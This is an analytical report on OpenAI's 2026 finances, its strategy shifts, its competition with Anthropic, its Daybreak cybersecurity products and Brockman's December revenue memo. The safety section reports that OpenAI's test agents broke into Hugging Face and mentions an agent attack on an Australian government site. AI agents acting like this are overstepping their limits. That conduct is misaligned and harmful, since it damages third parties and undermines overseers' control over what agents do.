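The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, although he was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to use a computer. The model also did poorly on software engineering in GDPx, and weakness in this area is damaging for a company whose business strategy began with coding.

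However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 48 days into the 61-day period between the end of September and the end of November. If the internal target rose steadily over that period, nearly four-fifths of the shortfall existed before customers could try the model and dislike it. The explanation is more plausible if OpenAI had expected most of the growth to follow the launch, or if customers had delayed buying while they waited for it. The Journal's sources might know whether either was true, but that information isn't in the summaries of their account.

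Competition fits the timing better. Ramp's records of token spending show Anthropic pulling sharply ahead of OpenAI during October. The sample is small, but the change came several weeks before GPT-6.2. Forlini also mentions Google's Neon model, released in late November, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December, but both came too late to explain much.

OpenAI's price cuts may also have held revenue down. They helped it win customers in the third quarter, but if OpenAI halves the price of a job, it has to sell twice as many to earn the same revenue. No source gives usage growth for October and November, so the size of this effect is unclear.

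박 also reports that both individuals and businesses raised their spending less than OpenAI had expected. A disappointing coding model doesn't easily explain why an ordinary ChatGPT user would decide against subscribing. The launch probably made a bad quarter worse, but OpenAI seems to have had a broader problem by October.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" and that its enterprise revenue rate had doubled in the third quarter. It also cited its advertising and Daybreak, its program for selling cybersecurity products. The revenue claim may well be accurate, but OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict the Journal's report, because the third quarter ended on 30 September, just as the reported stall began.

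### Two figures for one quarter's loss

Some accounts put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss (its operating costs minus its revenue) at $10.9 billion and others at $13.5 billion. The lower, "adjusted" figure excludes the shares OpenAI gives employees as part of their pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Journal, puts that stock pay at $2.6 billion for the quarter, which accounts for the whole difference.

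Stock pay doesn't use up cash, so the adjusted loss gives a better idea of how long OpenAI's money might last. The unadjusted loss is also useful because stock pay is a cost to the other owners, who end up with a smaller part of the company. Landymore reported the $10.9 billion in November without mentioning the adjustment, then in December gave $13.5 billion for the same quarter, so a reader of both articles could easily think the loss had grown.

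OpenAI's adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to about $10.9 billion in the third, although it fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Adding the adjusted losses to revenue gives costs of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, so costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Some of the extra cost must have gone into research for later models rather than into serving the new customers, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

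### How long the cash could last

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February. It burned $8 billion in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported the new forecast, citing people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, so the forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion a quarter for the rest of the year.

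According to 杨, the main causes were enormous contracts for computing power and hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and the consumer device that OpenAI kept in March. Closing Sora, which was reportedly losing about $1 million a day, could offset very little of these costs.

A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and the company told the Journal it had more than $130 billion at the end of the third quarter. That would last almost three years if OpenAI used up $45 billion a year.

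The forecast for 2027 is more fragile. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion that year while its revenue triples to about $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion. In practice it would save something, because serving fewer customers takes fewer chips, but it can't easily get out of the contracts it has already signed, which total about $750 billion by the end of the decade.

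OpenAI will also need more outside money even if its plans succeed. The company forecast in a July presentation, described by the Financial Times, that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. It has already burned part of that in 2026 and holds $130 billion, so it still needs to raise more than $100 billion.

#### A round that won't close

OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has already reduced the amount and the valuation and given investors more time to decide. By early November, it had raised the first $11 billion. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but the Financial Times reported that the company has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive.

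OpenAI has $130 billion and doesn't urgently need another $20 billion, so the difficulty is mostly about price. It wants a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, 47% more than the $852 billion that investors accepted in March. Relative to sales, however, the valuation has fallen from 35 times annualized revenue in March to about 25 times. If investors hesitate even at that price, they may doubt that OpenAI will keep growing, or they may prefer Anthropic's shares, which now trade publicly. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless opinion about AI improves quickly.

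### ChatGPT's users, subscribers and advertising

ChatGPT kept growing even though OpenAI had moved chips and people toward business products. It had 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, a third more than in March. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still wanted to increase this number, though Greg Brockman had just told staff that revenue now mattered more.

The number of paying users roughly doubled. In March, OpenAI reported just over 50 million subscribers, about 5.6% of weekly users. An article on 金融界 puts the later figure at nearly 100 million, or 8.5%, and another on the same site, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), puts it at more than 100 million.

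These numbers may not measure quite the same thing. 金融界 reports that the 8.5% was only slightly above the previous quarter's share, so most of the rise would have had to happen in the spring, when OpenAI's total revenue was growing slowly. Perhaps the new figure includes employees whose companies pay for ChatGPT, or perhaps many people signed up for Go, the cheapest plan. In March, OpenAI earned about $24 a month in consumer revenue per subscriber. In the third quarter, half of $10 billion divided among 100 million payers is about $17 a month, including advertising.

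Advertising grew fastest. Its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August and about $3 billion by early December. That is about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.50 a year per weekly user, so advertising has plenty of room to grow if people tolerate more ads.

The growth in advertising also makes the stall in October and November look worse. Total annualized revenue was flat while advertising probably added $1 billion or more. Subscriptions and business sales together must therefore have shrunk slightly, unless total revenue rose by an amount too small to show in the rounded figure of "about $50 billion".

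### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figures below are calculated from the growth rates both companies reported for the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion | 55% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | 37% |
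| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion | 37% |

OpenAI's revenue grew much more slowly than Anthropic's in the second quarter, when Anthropic's rose by 144%. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, about as fast as Anthropic's.

Anthropic's revenue figures include the share it pays to cloud partners. According to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, Anthropic pays these partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and half of its revenue came that way in 2025. If those proportions are still the same, subtracting the partners' share would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 8%, to about $15.6 billion, which is still more than 50% higher than OpenAI's.

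The two companies' revenues are much closer when their sales are counted in full. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July, and its third-quarter total suggests it was a little above $70 billion in September, when OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion on the same basis. So customers may have been spending almost as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's, but Anthropic receives far more of what its customers spend through cloud companies.

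The gap in profitability is much harder to dismiss. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of its revenue. OpenAI's was $13.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic has lost in its history, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic also took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent that quarter. An investor in both companies told the newspaper that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

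Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest IPO ever. 박 and Landymore say it raised $81 billion, while Dina says it raised more than $100 billion. Dina, citing the Financial Times, reported on 2 December that the company's value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, but Forlini wrote two days later that the shares were trading 45% above the IPO price. A 45% rise from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth almost $2.2 trillion, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measured from a different price.

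Anthropic went public before OpenAI. In March, people familiar with OpenAI's plans had said its IPO could come as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. When OpenAI does offer shares to the public, investors will be able to compare its accounts with those of Anthropic, which loses much less money.

### How much was due to the shift?

Nobody can know what OpenAI would have earned if it had kept Sora and its old strategy. Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it sold similar products to many of the same customers and didn't change its strategy in March. Its revenue rose about 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, while OpenAI's rose by roughly three-quarters. Demand for AI at work was clearly growing very fast whatever OpenAI did. If OpenAI had kept its first-quarter share of the two companies' combined revenue, its third-quarter revenue would have been nearly $15 billion, about 50%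 more than it was.

The shift didn't make OpenAI grow faster than its main rival, but it may have prevented a worse outcome. OpenAI's share stopped falling in the quarter when it released ChatGPT Work, and its enterprise revenue doubled. Of Bloomberg's three reasons for the recovery, the focus on agents is the most likely to have resulted from the March decisions, because the company built the new desktop app and moved Codex into it as part of that plan.

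It is less clear that the strategy produced OpenAI's new models and lower prices. OpenAI had already finished pretraining GPT-5.5 when it announced Sora's closure, and would have released the model under almost any strategy. Later models may have benefited more from the researchers and chips that OpenAI had moved. OpenAI could also have cut its prices while running a video app. 金融界 cites data that the Journal obtained from an outside company, which suggest that some businesses came to OpenAI because they wanted something cheaper than Claude. OpenAI needed a good coding agent to win these businesses, but OpenAI didn't cause their dissatisfaction with Anthropic's prices.

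Some of the growth came from products that were not part of the shift. The Information reported that demand for image models had helped raise API revenue. OpenAI had started testing ads in February, before Fidji Simo's speech, and its ad revenue depends mainly on ChatGPT's many free users.

Consumers also contributed substantially to revenue growth, despite OpenAI's turn to business. If businesses supplied half of the $50 billion in September, their spending had grown by about $15 billion since March, and consumer revenue by about $11 billion. Advertising was still too small to explain most of the consumer increase, so the rest must have come largely from subscriptions. Some of those subscribers presumably pay for Codex or ChatGPT Work, which would count toward the strategy's success, but OpenAI hasn't said how many.

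## Has OpenAI changed course again since April 2026?

OpenAI has mostly kept to the course it set in March. Over the summer, three senior executives stepped down, and Greg Brockman took over running the company day to day. In the autumn, OpenAI pushed hard to sell cybersecurity products, and on 3 December Brockman told staff to judge their projects by revenue rather than by the number of users. That instruction could still become a real change of strategy, depending on what OpenAI does about free users and long-term research.

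### Who left and who changed jobs

On 9 July, the day OpenAI released the desktop app that Fidji Simo had announced in March, she said she was giving up her post and becoming a part-time adviser to the company. Her illness had worsened during her medical leave, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, says many people had expected her to take on more once OpenAI went public, since she had already led Instacart through an IPO.

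Denise Dresser left OpenAI involuntarily. In August, Brockman called to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. She had led sales for eight months. Business sales were growing well at the time, so poor results don't obviously explain the decision.

The same month, Brad Lightcap announced that he was leaving to start something new. He had already handed over most of his work as chief operating officer in April, so his exit changed less than Dresser's.

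Sam Altman is still chief executive. But Brockman gained authority each time someone else stepped back, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, a newsletter post summarizing an article in The Verge. Brockman took over products when Simo went on leave, and a later reorganization gave him nearly all of the commercial side. When Dresser left, OpenAI's press release quoted Brockman rather than Altman.

Parekh thinks OpenAI was deliberately reassigning responsibilities before its IPO. That may be true of Dresser, whose replacement, Dali Rajic, had worked in cybersecurity software, the market Brockman wanted to enter. But it doesn't explain Simo's exit well, because illness forced her to leave. Brockman told CNBC that the departures were not unusual and that OpenAI's only get more scrutiny, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He has a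 point about the scrutiny, but at most large companies the heads of products, sales and operations don't all leave within five months.

### Selling cybersecurity

OpenAI sells its security products through a program called Daybreak. It includes versions of the GPT models given extra security training, the coding agent Codex, and Codex Security, which investigates flaws and helps repair them.

OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program's web page, divides the work into six stages. For a bank with an old payment system, Daybreak would first list the bank's software, then search it for flaws. If it found one that seemed to let an outsider alter a transfer, it would check whether the flaw was real, because false alarms waste engineers' time. It would then assign the repair, help write the corrected code, and show that the attack no longer worked.

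Most of this is ordinary work for a coding agent, so OpenAI could enter the market without building a separate kind of model like the one it built for Sora.

#### Who can buy it

Customers have to apply because a model that can find a way into a bank's computers could also help criminals. In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, studying malicious software and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red also lets customers simulate attacks, and its models refuse fewer risky requests.

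OpenAI released the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of Red customers in early November. It planned to offer the model to the rest of that tier within weeks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

OpenAI is mainly pursuing large companies. On 3 September it invited about 300 security chiefs to its headquarters, including some from the 100 largest American companies (Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026)). That day it also promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that run essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The promise may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, since subsidized access uses its own computing power rather than cash. It will also bring in little revenue at first, though some of these organizations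 may become paying customers.

Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, almost twice as much as in 2025. If OpenAI won a tenth of that, its revenue from this market would be about $5 billion a year, or a tenth of its annualized revenue in November. But Google and Anthropic also offer their strongest security models to approved customers, and established security companies will compete for the same spending.

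OpenAI apparently hopes to make cybersecurity a bigger business than coding. In late November, The Information published a newsletter headlined *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*. The two businesses will be hard to compare even if OpenAI publishes figures, because a programmer who uses Codex to fix a security flaw is doing both coding and security work.

#### The dispute over safety

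The Information's November article on Brockman describes him as pushing OpenAI toward cybersecurity and "a Showdown Over AI Safety." The abilities of GPT-6 Cyber show why people might disagree about safety. According to OpenAI, researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those Linux flaws, 588 were new. A similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol in July produced less than a fifth as many Linux attacks.

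The Linux attacks require existing access to the machine, so a stranger could not use them to break in from the internet. But an attacker with an ordinary employee's stolen login could use one to take complete control of a server.

The argument for selling such a model is that attackers are getting similar tools anyway, and defenders need time to fix their software first. OpenAI can also watch how approved customers use the model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that OpenAI was preparing a product to help customers run the model, which would also make misuse easier to spot.

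However, OpenAI has recently misjudged its own models. After its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brockman admitted on his blog that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its AI, and he promised stricter safety requirements. Forlini also lists an attack on an Australian government site among a string of incidents involving agents from OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI's case for training some models to refuse less is weaker if it can't reliably predict what its models will do.

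OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because businesses have more reason to buy AI for defense as AI makes attacks more common. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's own blog post about the Hugging Face attack ended by encouraging other organizations to apply for access to its models. The post therefore advertised OpenAI's models while reporting a safety failure. Fortune found no evidence for the suspicion that OpenAI had staged the incident, and reported that the company's safety staff were alarmed by it.

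#### Was this a new direction?

OpenAI released its first cybersecurity model in April. On 29 April it published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for giving more defenders access to AI. It released new models in June and August. It also hired a sales chief from the cybersecurity industry in August, then added the $1 billion promise and a stronger model in the autumn. These products were a specialized form of coding, sold to the business customers OpenAI had wanted since March.

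### The memo of 3 December

On Thursday, 3 December, Brockman sent OpenAI's staff a memo saying the company should try to maximize "time-discounted revenue", which he called the "north star". The term means the revenue OpenAI expects in future, with later money counting for less. Bloomberg saw the memo and reported on it the next day. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary, explains the term in the same way. In the statement it quotes, OpenAI talks about sales growth and doesn't dispute the memo.

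Brockman told everyone to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" because they "require a second step to turn into revenue", though OpenAI reportedly still wants more of them.

Brockman also wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months, since "two years is an eternity in AI". *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he expected more scrutiny once OpenAI went public. He thought staff should welcome pressure that made the company more disciplined and resist pressure that got in the way of its mission.

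Some long-term work continues, such as AI for developing drugs, which Brockman named as an example. He also wrote that OpenAI would keep its general reasoning models among the best in the world, though he justified them by their commercial value, as "the most important foundation of two-year revenue".

#### How discounting works

People usually prefer $100 today to $100 in two years because they could invest today's money, and the later payment might never come. Discounting accounts for this by reducing the value of later payments. At a discount rate of 20% a year, $100 expected in two years is worth about $69 today ($100 divided by 1.2 twice).

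| When OpenAI would receive $100 | Value today at 10% a year | Value today at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In six months | $95 | $91 |
| In two years | $83 | $69 |
| In ten years | $39 | $16 |

Suppose one team can bring in $80 in six months and another can bring in $100 in two years. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the first project is worth $73 today and the second $69, so the first ranks higher. At 10%, the values are $76 and $83, and the order reverses. The choice of rate can therefore determine which projects survive. Press accounts of the memo don't include a discount rate.

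The last row helps explain why drug development needs special treatment. A new drug commonly takes a decade or more to reach patients, and at 20% a year, it loses five-sixths of its value in ten years.

Constantin's description of the new measure as "near-term revenue" isn't quite right, because discounting favors early money but a large enough later payment is still worth more. At a 20% discount rate, $1,000 in two years is worth more than $500 in six months. The pressure on staff to produce quick results comes mainly from the instruction to plan over six months.

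### The case for counting revenue

OpenAI had misjudged a product by its user numbers before. Sora had many early downloads, but it gave away videos that were expensive to make and earned very little. If OpenAI had considered early on how Sora would make money, it might have kept the app smaller or charged for it sooner.

Short plans also suit OpenAI's product history. The Sora app and the Atlas browser each lasted less than ten months, so most of a detailed two-year plan for either would have been wasted.

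Money is the most pressing reason. OpenAI is using up cash quickly and struggling to complete a funding round, so a promise of revenue in 2030 doesn't help much now. Brockman also linked revenue to efficiency. If OpenAI can answer the same question with fewer chips, it can use the rest to serve paying customers.

Free users still have value under this measure, because advertising earns money from them and some will subscribe later. A team that improves the free version can justify its work, but it now has to estimate how much revenue those users will bring in and when.

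### The case against it

Codex is a good counterexample. Its cloud version didn't win over many outside developers in 2025, but Codex later became the base of OpenAI's most important product for businesses. A manager who looked mainly at six-month revenue in 2025 might well have closed it. Someone with enough foresight could have defended Codex by its later revenue, but Brockman now distrusts forecasts of revenue two years away.

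Revenue also leaves out costs. A project that sells $100 of computing scores $100, even if the computing costs OpenAI $150 to provide. This matters a great deal because OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Brockman's remarks about efficiency address part of the problem, but a team under pressure to increase revenue could still do so by selling too cheaply. Discounted profit would be a safer target, though harder to calculate when many products share the same models and chips.

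#### Free users

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, so roughly 1.1 billion of its weekly users don't. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone else. In *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, Neely (2026) says the free and cheap versions will stay but sees a change in whom OpenAI is building its products for.

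OpenAI already did some of this by giving subscribers stronger models and higher limits. The memo makes the practice a general rule. Free users are likely to wait longer for new features, especially those that need a lot of compute.

This could hurt OpenAI's business sales too. In March the company argued that people who use ChatGPT at home help bring it into their workplaces. If so, when a student gets a poor free version and switches to Gemini, OpenAI may lose a business customer some years later. It would be very hard to account for that loss in a six-month plan.

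#### Safety work

Safety research rarely earns money directly. It can prevent accidents that would drive customers away, but the revenue this saves is hard to estimate. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could also cost OpenAI money, but a measure based on revenue excludes legal costs and fines, so it would reflect the lawsuit only if customers left.

Discounting gives little reason to rush a launch. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a two-month delay reduces the value of $100 by only $3. A manager who calculated this properly would accept two more months of testing if it made a costly failure even slightly less likely. The danger of a rushed launch comes more from the six-month horizon, since two months of tests take up a third of it, and from the fear that a competitor will release something first. GPT-6 Cyber is an obvious product to watch for this pressure, because OpenAI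 loses revenue whenever it turns away a customer as too risky.

In the press accounts, Brockman's examples of protected long-term work don't include safety research. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a very critical blog essay, notes that OpenAI confirmed in February that it had closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader "chief futurist". That was before the memo, so the memo can't be responsible for it. Safety staff can quote Brockman's line about resisting pressure that harms the mission, but the line doesn't give them a budget.

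#### Long research

Research that supports the GPT models seems fairly safe, because Brockman expects those models to bring in most of the money. The people who moved from Sora to robotics have more reason to worry, because Brockman said in April that robotics was still at the research stage, so it is unlikely to earn much within six months. OpenAI lost senior researchers in early 2026 as it moved resources from long-term work to ChatGPT, and more could leave because of a revenue test.

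OpenAI can't plan everything on a short horizon. Its data center leases and computing contracts run for many years, so it needs customers for far longer than the six months its staff may plan for.

### Which changes were really new?

This section treats OpenAI as having changed strategy if it moved money, staff or chips from one purpose to another and kept them there, not if it only adopted a new slogan. The table applies this test to the main changes since 2025.

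| Date | Stated priority | What moved | New or continued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2025 | Many large projects at once | Launched the Sora app, Instant Checkout and Atlas; bought Jony Ive's startup | New |
| December 2025 | Improve ChatGPT | Delayed advertising, Pulse and shopping agents; moved resources to ChatGPT | Temporary interruption |
| January and February 2026 | Advertising and agents | Started testing ads; released the Codex app; hired Peter Steinberger | Return to delayed plans, with more weight on agents |
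| March and April 2026 | Coding and business users | Closed Sora; cancelled its next model; moved chips to GPT models and Sora's researchers to robotics | New |
| May to July 2026 | Agents for office work | Set up the $4 billion Deployment Company; released ChatGPT Work | Continued |
| August 2026 | No new one | Dresser left; Rajic arrived; Brockman ran daily operations | Change of leaders |
| September to November 2026 | Cybersecurity | Promised $1 billion of help; released GPT-6 Cyber | Continued |
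| 3 December 2026 | Time-discounted revenue | No cuts or transfers reported so far | Continued, so far |

Since its expansion in 2025, OpenAI has clearly changed course only in March and April 2026, when it closed a whole line of products and gave up the research needed to bring it back soon. It reportedly considered reviving Sora in October, so even that decision may not be final. The "code red" of December 2025 was more abrupt, but Altman meant it to last only weeks, and the advertising test was back on the schedule by mid-January.

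Disappointing revenue seems to have contributed to both the March decisions and the December memo. According to Сизов, ChatGPT missed OpenAI's internal revenue targets in late 2025, which encouraged the company to focus on coding tools. A year later, Brockman sent his memo on the day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fallen about 20% short of another internal target. The memo was probably in preparation before the article appeared, but Brockman must have known the sales figures.

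The two decisions also have similar aims. In March, Simo wanted to turn ChatGPT's users into paying customers who used a lot of compute for their work. Brockman has now extended that plan to the whole company by telling every team to ask how its work will bring in money, whether through agents, advertising or security products.

The newest part of the memo is that it ranks weekly users lower. Simo and OpenAI's March announcement both presented ChatGPT's huge audience as a major advantage, and during the code red Altman had put improving ChatGPT for ordinary users ahead of advertising revenue. If OpenAI now tightens the limits on free use or closes research that isn't expected to bring in revenue soon, the memo will have changed more than how the company measures success.
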